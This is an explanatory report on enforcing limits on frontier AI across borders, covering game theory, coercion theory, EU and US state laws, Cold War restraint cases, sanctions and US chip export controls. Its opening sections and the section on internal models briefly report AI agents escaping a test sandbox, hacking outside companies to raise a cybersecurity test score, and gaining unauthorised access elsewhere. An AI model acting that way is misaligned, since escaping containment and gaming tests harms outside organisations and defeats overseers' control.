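# Enforcing Limits on AI Across Borders by Coercion or by Negotiated Arms Control

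## Why one country's limits on AI may not be enough

Frontier AI means the most capable artificial intelligence systems at a given time. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these systems by running learning algorithms on very large numbers of specialised chips in data centres. A limit on frontier AI is any rule that restricts this work, such as a cap on the computing power ("compute") a developer may use or a safety test that a system must pass before its training continues. Governments can write such rules for companies in their own territory, but they have no authority over companies elsewhere. People who want limits to hold everywhere have therefore turned to coercion, which uses threatened or actual harm to change what another state does, and arms control, in which potential enemies agree to limit the weapons or capabilities they develop, hold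 or use.

### Why some people want limits

Much of the concern in 2026 was about loss of control, the possibility that AI systems will act against the wishes of the people who run them and nobody will be able to stop them. In July, the American company OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two outside companies, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The lead sponsors of three American state laws on frontier AI called such behaviour a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

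AI that does AI research raises a larger version of the worry. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that the company's model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code being added to its systems that May. The paper also described a future in which AI can design its own successor, though it did not claim that AI could do so yet. In that future, the occasional misbehaviour of today's models compounds from one generation to the next until people lose control. AI designing its own successors might eventually lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks.

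Misuse is the more familiar danger because a person is responsible for it. The Center for American Progress, in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), lists cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure, and individuals becoming better able to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another fear is that one state will get so far ahead in AI that it gains a decisive military advantage. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned of authoritarian governments building models "more powerful than those built by the US" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

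This fear of a rival's lead conflicts with the worries about loss of control and misuse. Those are reasons to slow everyone down, but a country that fears a rival has reason to slow only the rival and continue its own AI development.

### How development can move elsewhere

If one country adopts a strict limit and the others do not, its developers slow down while developers abroad carry on, and after a while the most capable systems come from places where the limit does not apply. Anthropic said that a pause by one lab would have a similar result: it "would change who the front-runner is" and accomplish little else. The Center for American Progress quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent applying the same reasoning to countries in September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

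Many people inside the industry describe the same pressure. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported on "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. In the text, which the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the signatories wrote that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". By one count that thezvi cites, the signatories made up about 4 per cent of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI lab, DeepMind, though they included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. Semafor noted in *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race* that Amodei and the head of DeepMind had both said earlier in the year that a slower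 pace would be safer but that they could not slow down alone. Companies that profit from speed have an interest in believing this. Their statements are good evidence of how they will behave, but weaker evidence of how much they would lose by slowing down.

AI development also spreads without anyone deciding to move it. Writing as OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026) points out in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that models, research and technical expertise travel between countries. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and no later rule can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

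It is uncertain how much of this would happen after an American limit, because Chinese developers may depend on American ones. One form of dependence is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, says that slowing American companies would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distil and less worth stealing. *America First*, from the newsletter mtslive, goes further and suggests that the United States might slow the whole world without a treaty. It calls this speculation, concedes that Chinese labs invented techniques that American labs now use, and notes that there is no good measure of how much Chinese progress derives from American models.

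Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise allow that domestic regulation might be enough for a time, as long as the United States kept its lead through strong export controls on chips and very strong security around its models. All these arguments assume that the country imposing the limit is ahead and stays ahead. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, raises the different objection that safety measures affect the race too little to matter. That may well be right for testing and reporting rules, but the argument does not apply to a long halt in development.

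### Two kinds of coordination problem

In a coordination problem, each party would gain if all held back, but each has reason to go ahead if it doubts that the others will hold back or hopes to take advantage of their restraint. These two motives need different remedies, and game theorists separate them with two simple games. In the tables below, countries A and B each choose whether to hold back or go ahead. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, with 3 for a country's best outcome and 0 for its worst.

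In the prisoner's dilemma, each country likes best to go ahead while the other holds back.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A goes ahead | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 2 by holding back and 3 by going ahead. If B goes ahead, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by going ahead. So A does better by going ahead, whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both go ahead and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by holding back.

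The stag hunt is named after a story by Rousseau, which Jervis (1978) retells in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, a classic article on why states arm against each other. Every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, and the hunters will catch a stag if they work together, but if one of them leaves to chase a rabbit, the rest get nothing.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
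| A goes ahead | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here mutual restraint is the best outcome for both countries, and neither gains by breaking the limits if the other keeps to them. A country goes ahead only because it fears the other will.

If we treat the numbers as amounts and let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back, then in the prisoner's dilemma A can expect 2*p* from holding back and 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, from going ahead. Going ahead is better by 1 whatever *p* is, so A would go ahead even if it were certain that B would hold back. A penalty of more than 1 on going ahead reverses the choice for both countries, which is why the prisoner's dilemma needs enforcement. In the stag hunt A can expect 3*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from going ahead, so holding back is better when *p* exceeds one half. A mainly needs good evidence that B will hold back too.

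How much reassurance A needs depends on what A would lose by being wrong. If the payoff for holding back alone falls from 0 to −3, because the other side's lead would be ruinous, *p* must exceed four fifths. Jervis thought the fear of being exploited was the strongest force driving states apart. The American debate over the hydrogen bomb was mainly about how dangerous it would be to fall behind. Opponents of a crash programme believed the United States could safely let the Soviet Union get ahead for a time, while supporters believed a Soviet lead would be catastrophic.

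A breakout is a party's rapid move, secret or open, past an agreement's limits. The response window is the time other parties have to respond before the breakout gives a lasting advantage. A long window makes misplaced trust less harmful, because a country can hold back, watch, and still catch up. Verification means collecting and assessing evidence of whether a party is keeping an agreement. It raises *p* in the stag hunt and lets enforcers identify whom to penalise in the prisoner's dilemma.

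Repetition can also make cooperation easier in a prisoner's dilemma. Jervis observed that when the same players expect to keep meeting indefinitely, each can respond to cheating by refusing to cooperate in the next round, and that dividing a large agreement into small steps limits the loss from any one betrayal. These protections may be weaker for AI than for trade or border disputes, because if one country gained a lasting lead by breaking the limits, the others would have no later round in which to respond.

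Axios called the AI race a "classic prisoner's dilemma". Yet Anthropic says it expects it would slow down if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. That position better fits a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating if the others cooperate too. Which game better describes the United States and China is disputed.

### The security dilemma

Two countries that want only to be safe can still end up in a race, because many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Jervis calls this the security dilemma. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping. That navy could also raid any coast and cut off any rival's trade, so Germany had reason to fear it whatever Britain intended.

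Something similar happens with AI chips. American officials restrict exports of advanced chips to China, citing national security. According to the Center for American Progress, Beijing complains that the restrictions are an attempt to hold back Chinese development. Jervis thought the security dilemma was worst when leaders did not know they were in it. A government that is sure everyone can see its intentions will read a rival's defensive build-up as proof of aggression and respond with more arms. It is also dangerous to mistake an aggressive state for a frightened one. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler's grievances as limited and legitimate, and their conciliation helped him. Reassurance is the right policy only towards a rival that wants to be left in peace, and a government can seldom be certain that its rival does.

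### Deterrence, compellence, denial and assurance

The economist Thomas Schelling set out the standard vocabulary of threats in his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Its opening chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, contrasts taking what you want with making someone give it to you. Coercion is the second of these, and it succeeds only if the victim decides to comply.

Deterrence is a threat meant to keep a state from doing something it has not yet started. In *Coercion Theory*, Biddle (2020) gives the example of a householder who puts up a sign advertising a burglar alarm. The householder can wait indefinitely with little effort, and nothing happens unless a burglar tries to get in.

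Compellence, a word Schelling coined, is a threat or pressure meant to make a state stop or undo something it is already doing. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling describes landlords who want a tenant out and turn off the water and electricity until the tenant leaves. Compellence is harder than deterrence because the side applying the pressure has to move first and bear the burden for as long as the other side holds out. It must also set a deadline and make clear how much compliance is enough, since "go back" doesn't specify how far. Biddle cites a review of five empirical studies which concluded that compellence succeeds only about 35 per cent of the time. That figure covers many kinds of disputes, so it is only a starting point for judging threats over AI.

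Denial means making an activity slower, or physically or commercially impossible, whether or not the target agrees to stop. It is the act of blocking, whereas "deterrence by denial", a term used by military writers, is a threat to make an attack fail. Schelling observed that force differs from coercion as often in its purpose as in its instrument. A ban on chip exports is denial if the aim is to keep chips from a rival's programme, and compellence if the government offers to lift the ban once the programme stops.

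Every coercive threat needs an assurance, which is a credible promise that pressure will end, or will not come, if the target complies. "One more step and I shoot" gives a person no reason to stand still unless standing still prevents the shot. Blackmailers have trouble giving this assurance because a victim who pays has little reason to believe that the demands will stop. Deterrence makes the promise easy to believe, since each day without punishment confirms it. A state that gives something up under compellence has to wonder whether another demand will follow.

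### Who could enforce a limit

Enforcing limits on AI requires someone who can penalise, block or reward developers, and no world government exists to do it. The United States and China, which the Center for American Progress describes as the two leading AI powers, matter most because nearly all frontier developers answer to one government or the other. Beyond them, the best point of control is the supply of chips, which Scher and Thiergart judge to be narrow and open to monitoring. Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that most developers use, while Google and a few others design their own. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones. ASML of the Netherlands builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits on them, and for years it has been the only supplier of the most advanced type. Governments that can direct these firms have leverage even over a state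 that refuses to join an agreement, as long as that state cannot make good chips itself. China is working to escape that leverage. Its best-known chip designer is Huawei, and its largest chip manufacturer is SMIC.

### Three meanings of "work"

Debates about whether sanctions, raids or treaties work often conflate three results. A measure may delay a programme, so that the state reaches a given capability later. It may prevent the programme from ever reaching that capability, because the state is unable to proceed. Or it may lead the state to accept lasting restraint, meaning it could proceed, or could rebuild the means to do so, but chooses not to.

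Delay, prevention and restraint each need a different test. A delay can be judged by how much time the measure gained and whether anyone used it. The Center for American Progress considers time what efforts to keep AI under control lack most, so even a short delay could be valuable. Prevention has to last as long as the state still wants the capability. Restraint can be judged by what a state does once the pressure eases. Schelling made a related point about jails, which succeed by holding many people if their purpose is to confine criminals, but few if it is to deter crime.

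The same measure can do well on one test and badly on another. An attack on a rival's data centres might set its AI programme back two years but also persuade its leaders to rebuild in secret. The attack would then have delayed the programme without preventing it, and made lasting restraint harder to achieve.

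## Rules enforced inside one country

Domestic law is the easiest limit to enforce, because a government can inspect, fine or close a company on its own territory without another state's consent. The law can require developers to test their models, report accidents and hold back a dangerous release. It does not bind developers abroad, whose systems can still harm people in a country that has banned the development of such systems.

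### What the laws require

The European Union and three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have laws written for the largest models. None of these laws caps compute or prohibits developers from reaching a specific capability.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A company that offers such a model must evaluate it (including by attacking it to find weaknesses), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines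 (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026).

The three state laws all cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure, and place most duties on "large frontier developers", whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Under California's SB 53, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reprints, such a company must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It must also publish a report with each new model. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evading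 control.

California's *CA SB53*, New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) differ mainly in their deadlines, audits and penalties. The Illinois dates below are from the signed act, which Morrison Foerster summarises in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
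|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York |
| Outside checks | AI Office may evaluate the model | No compulsory audit | No compulsory audit | Independent audit every year |
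| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

The state laws mostly hold companies to their own promises. A developer whose framework says it will stop at a certain level of danger breaks the law if it carries on. But it may rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The penalties are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. The EU could fine a company with €20 billion in turnover up to €600 million. New York's legislature originally set the maximum at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, then cut both by 90 per cent to bring the law closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York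 Amends the RAISE Act*. The legislature also dropped the clause that came closest to a real limit, which would have barred companies from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

The federal government may weaken the state laws further. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

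The EU has the stronger powers and has begun to use them. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September a spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But the Office has few people for this work. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and a study cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

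### How local rules reach other countries

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way the rest of the world ends up following EU rules. Foreign companies that want European customers adapt their products to those rules, and if making a separate version for other markets is too expensive, they sell the European version everywhere. Other governments also copy EU laws.

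On paper, market access extends these laws to developers based elsewhere. The state laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, which Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, takes to mean every major frontier developer in the world. How much the rules change what people elsewhere receive depends on what is hard to vary by country. A safety behaviour trained into a model will probably be present wherever the model is used. Release dates and paperwork are easier to vary, and in 2024 Meta withheld from the EU new models that could process images, citing regulatory uncertainty.

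In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), written while the AI Act was still a draft, Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively concluded that market access and imitation would both spread parts of the Act abroad. They thought the market effect was most likely for large American technology companies selling what the Act calls "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

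That part of the forecast remains untested because the EU has postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). For the largest models, the market effect is hard to measure. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so a published framework is weak evidence that any law caused it.

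Governments have imitated one another's AI laws, and much of that imitation started from California. Governor Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and within a year New York had rewritten its law to match and Illinois had used both as models. The EU has had some influence too. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) points out that laws in South Korea and Vietnam treat AI as a product to be made safe, as the AI Act does, though a shared approach does not prove copying. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would let developers meet one of its requirements by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety rules. So far, the rules that have spread cover disclosure and risk management. No country has enacted a halt to frontier development that others could copy.

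### Where domestic rules stop working

Companies are more likely to relocate to escape a strict limit than to escape these laws. New York's act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so a company that moved its data centres but kept its New York customers would still be covered. A ban on training would give it a reason to move its training elsewhere. Moving would be slow because a frontier developer needs a huge supply of chips, electricity and skilled staff, but a ban lasting several years would leave enough time.

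A country cannot use market access to enforce its rules on a developer that does not need its market. A Chinese company that earns its money at home can ignore a fine from Illinois, and a military laboratory does not sell its systems. The AI Act excludes military uses, and the state laws exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definition of catastrophic risk.

The AI Act applies to the publisher of an open-weight model with systemic risk, and the Commission could order the publisher to withdraw it. But when someone runs a downloaded copy at home, the AI Office has no provider to question.

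The hardest case is a model that a company uses only internally. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and its preamble suggests that some internal use also falls outside the rules. This became a practical question in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had escaped and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) describes the requests that the AI Office sent about these incidents after judging the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, notes that Google disclosed a similar one in September.

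California's law places only light requirements on developers' internal use of AI. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, through a confidential portal that Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* provides. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that legislators removed internal models from the public disclosure rules. If AI that does AI research is the main danger, this gap matters more than the others, because the most dangerous system may do that research before it goes on sale.

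### Restraint as a signal

A country that limits itself may also hope to persuade others to follow. This requires a rival to learn something about the country's intentions from its restraint, which is possible only if a country planning to cheat would be less likely to show the same restraint.

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the country wants mutual restraint and a 60 per cent chance that it wants to get ahead. Suppose too that a country that wants restraint would adopt a burdensome limit with probability 0.8, and one that wants to get ahead would do so with probability 0.2. When the rival sees the limit, it should raise its estimate that the country wants restraint to (0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2), or about 73 per cent. That is above the 50 per cent needed in the stag hunt described earlier, but below the 80 per cent needed if falling behind would be ruinous.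 If the limit is so light that both kinds of country are equally likely to adopt it, the estimate stays at 40 per cent. A law that mainly requires companies to publish documents is close to this last case.

Governments tried unilateral restraint several times during the Cold War, with very different results.

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, dispose of its stocks and confine its research to defence, such as vaccines. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, which are poisons produced by living things. He made neither decision conditional on the Soviet Union doing the same. His advisers considered biological weapons unreliable and thought nuclear arms already deterred an attack. Some scientists also warned that an American programme would show poorer states how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

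In 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its demand that chemical and biological weapons be negotiated together, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no system of verification, opened for signature in April 1972. The Soviet government signed it and then secretly built up a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States had destroyed its own stocks, at a real sacrifice, but this did not persuade the people it most needed to persuade. Ken Alibek, once a deputy head of the Soviet programme, wrote in the memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and assumed the Americans were hiding their work better.

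**Nuclear tests, 1958–61.** In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. The United States and Britain completed their own series first. Talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October, and all three countries stopped testing after two more Soviet explosions in early November. The halt rested on parallel statements rather than a treaty. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, promising only to give notice. France, which had never joined the halt, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

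The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961, days after announcing that it would, and set off more than 50 devices in about two months, including the largest bomb ever exploded. Preparing such a series takes a long time, so the work must have begun while Soviet diplomats were still negotiating. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks later. President Kennedy said the following March that Americans had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

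**Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991.** On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove tactical ones from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers off alert. Bush asked the Soviet Union to respond in kind but did not wait for it to agree. Eight days later President Gorbachev announced similar withdrawals and a one-year pause in nuclear testing. The two countries took thousands of warheads out of service without agreeing on a treaty or inspections, and American officials later doubted that Russia had kept all of its promises.

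How much each government wanted what it was giving up explains the difference better than verification does, since none of the three arrangements included inspections, and large nuclear tests were the easiest of these activities to detect from abroad. In 1991 both sides had their own reasons to withdraw the weapons. A failed coup in Moscow that August had raised fears about who controlled thousands of small, scattered warheads, and the armies these weapons were meant to stop were leaving central Europe. By contrast, both sides used nuclear tests to develop new warheads, and the longer they went without testing, the more they had to gain from a sudden new series. The moratorium was also easy to reverse, while the United States could not quickly replace the germs it had destroyed. The biological case fits this explanation only partly, because Washington had little use for the weapons, but Moscow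 evidently wanted them and renounced them only in public.

Three famous cases cannot establish a rule, but a pause in frontier AI looks more like the test moratorium than the withdrawals of 1991. Both leading countries value frontier AI development highly, a developer could restart training at short notice, and preparations for a restart would be much harder to detect than a nuclear explosion.

### Spending a lead on safety

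Some advocates of limits think the leading country can restrain its own developers without waiting for other countries to respond. They assume that its developers are some months ahead of the nearest foreign rival, and that extra months of safety work before each major step would make loss of control less likely. If the lead is long enough to cover those months, the country can become safer and still stay ahead. Soares describes an essay by Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for a pause so that safety research can catch up. A domestic law is well suited to this because it slows all of a country's companies together, so none falls behind its domestic competitors.

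The size of the lead is uncertain, and how long a leader that pauses stays ahead depends partly on how much its followers copy from it. But the main objection would hold even if the lead were long and well measured. The leader can use the time to make its own systems safer, but the follower later reaches the same capability, perhaps without doing any of that work, and an AI system that escapes human control endangers everyone wherever it was built.

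Defenders of the argument have two replies. The leader could publish its safety methods, and followers would have some reason to adopt them, since no government wants to lose control of its own AI. That seems plausible for methods that take little effort, and less so for any that would slow a country trying to catch up. The leader could also use its safer AI to defend against followers' AI. It would probably need AI well ahead of theirs to do so, which means it could not use up its whole lead on safety.

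## Sanctions and chip export controls

A state can put economic pressure on an AI programme abroad without using force. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, the most sustained attempt so far by one state to hold back another's frontier AI. These controls are mainly meant to deny China the technology, whereas most research on sanctions concerns attempts to make a government change its policy.

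### How economic pressure is supposed to work

A government may cut off trade to inflict losses that the target can end by changing its policy, or to deny the target something that is hard to make or buy elsewhere. Or it may only threaten to cut off trade and hope that the threat is enough.

In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) reserves the term "economic sanctions" for pressure that works by imposing economic losses. Leaders may decide that a policy isn't worth the losses, or an impoverished public may force them to give way. Pape uses "strategic embargo" for withholding particular critical goods to prevent or delay an adversary's military progress. Such an embargo is a form of denial, so it should be judged by what the target fails to build.

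The longest strategic embargo of the last century had mixed results. From about 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies withheld militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc through a committee known as CoCom. Soviet computing fell years behind, though central planning was probably partly to blame. Some restricted technology still got through, as when a Toshiba subsidiary sold the Soviet navy milling machines in the early 1980s that could make quieter submarine propellers. The embargo also didn't stop the Soviet Union from building more nuclear weapons than the United States had.

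### How often sanctions succeed

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, third edition, 2007) is the standard study of sanctions that aim to change policy. It covers 174 cases, from the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War to threatened sanctions against Ecuador in 2000, and finds that sanctions achieved their goals in about a third of them. It scores each case from 1 to 4 on both how far the government imposing sanctions got what it wanted and how much the sanctions contributed. It then multiplies the two scores and counts a result of 9 or more as a success.

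The second edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* reported that sanctions succeeded in 40 of 115 cases. Pape reviewed those 40 and accepted only five. He found that force had settled 18 of the other 35, and that in eight there was no evidence that the target had made the concession. Six were not economic sanctions, and three were too unclear to judge. His count lowers the success rate from about a third to about 4 per cent.

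Kimberly Ann Elliott, a co-author of the study, disputed Pape's recount in a later exchange, to which Pape contributed *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Much of the gap between the two figures comes from cases that combined sanctions with force, because Hufbauer and colleagues asked whether sanctions helped and Pape asked whether they were enough on their own. Pape's lower figure is therefore more relevant to enforcing a limit on AI through trade alone.

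The success of sanctions also depends on the target. Cato Unbound, an online magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, reports that sanctions succeeded in 46 per cent of cases where the two countries had cordial relations beforehand and 18 per cent where they were antagonists. They succeeded in 47 per cent of cases against democracies and 27 per cent against autocracies. China is an autocracy and, by now, an antagonist. Successful cases lasted 4.4 years on average, which could be too slow for AI, where a new generation of models arrives every few months.

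Pape's explanation for the poor record of sanctions fits China fairly well. Nationalism makes people willing to endure hardship rather than give in to foreigners, and a modern state can find substitutes for much of what it loses. An unpopular government can often shift the losses onto its opponents.

Sanctions, like all coercive threats, also need a credible assurance that compliance will bring relief. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, argues that the United States can no longer credibly offer relief to states that give up nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq dismantled its weapons of mass destruction after the 1991 Gulf War, yet severe sanctions stayed in place and the United States invaded in 2003. That history gives other governments less reason to expect that compliance will be rewarded.

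### Threats that never become sanctions

All these success rates may be too low, because they miss or undercount the threats that worked. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), the political scientist Daniel Drezner argued that targets willing to yield usually do so when threatened, before sanctions are imposed. As a result, governments impose sanctions mainly on the targets least likely to yield.

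Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, tested this idea on nuclear weapons, using a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made the threat of American sanctions credible. From then on, sanctions failed to halt programmes already under way, but they deterred other states from starting one. The states that still started programmes were isolated and had little to lose.

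An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 20 governments would start a weapons programme if nobody threatened them. Fifteen depend heavily on American trade and protection, and the threat of sanctions stops 12 of them. The other three go ahead, as do the five that are not dependent. The United States imposes sanctions on all eight, and one gives up. Counting only imposed sanctions gives a success rate of one in eight, or 12.5 per cent, even though the policy has stopped 13 of the 20 programmes, or 65 per cent.

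The history of nuclear weapons programmes fits this argument. According to a profile of Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Brown University, nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since. South Korea and Taiwan had already started theirs when American pressure persuaded them to stop, so dependence on the United States can sometimes end a programme that is under way. The cause of the decline is less certain. Scholars reviewing Miller's later book on ISSForum objected that it neglected the Soviet Union's efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons and the new controls that supplier countries placed on nuclear technology in the mid-1970s.

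If Miller is right, China is a poor target for sanctions over AI. Its frontier programmes are well under way, and its government has spent years reducing its dependence on the United States. A country that has no frontier developers yet and would have to import all its chips would be much easier to deter.

### From the first rule to the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office in the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the first broad rule on chip exports to China on 7 October 2022. Companies needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse, to sell China any chip that exceeded limits on both its computing speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the leading chips for AI, exceeded both. The rule also covered machines for making advanced chips, and barred Americans from helping Chinese factories make such chips.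 Japan and the Netherlands, which make many of those machines, adopted their own controls in 2023.

Nvidia quickly designed versions of its chips for China that the export controls allowed. These chips, the A800 and H800, did most AI calculations as fast as the originals but exchanged data more slowly. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. It released V3 in December 2024 and a reasoning model built on it a month later, and the two models convinced many people that China was close behind.

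BIS had closed the gap in October 2023 by switching to total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number the chip handles. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, well above the main limit of 4,800. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400. Its fast memory made it good at running models, but it was much less good at training them. In December 2024 BIS added controls on the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

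Policy then reversed several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the rule. It had blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, but in July it said it would allow them again, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue from them. On 8 December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which calculates as fast as an H100 and has more memory. The Justice Department announced the same day that it had broken up a ring that smuggled H100s and H200s.

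A January 2026 rule put the H200 decision into effect. BIS would consider applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. Laboratories in the United States had to test the chips first, sales to China could not exceed half of Nvidia's American sales of the chip, and the government collected a 25 per cent tariff. The H200 had nearly seven times the H20's processing performance and was far more powerful than any AI chip the United States had allowed into China since it tightened the limits in October 2023.

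Beijing then imposed its own restrictions on the H200. Reuters reported in January that customs officers had told agents the chips were not permitted and that officials had told Chinese companies to buy them only when necessary. At the end of the month the government approved some purchases with conditions. In late February Nvidia's finance chief said the company had earned nothing yet from H200 sales to China and did not know whether Beijing would allow imports. Chinese officials had already discouraged purchases of the H20 the summer before, saying the chip might contain hidden ways to track or disable it.

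### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese developers can get around the controls by smuggling chips into China or using chips in other countries. Smuggling usually relies on a company in a third country that buys servers, supposedly for its own use, and sends them on to China. People outside the trade know little about how many chips are smuggled. Researchers at CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

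Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips, became the best-known suspected case of chip diversion in 2026. A federal indictment alleges that it helped divert chips to China, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

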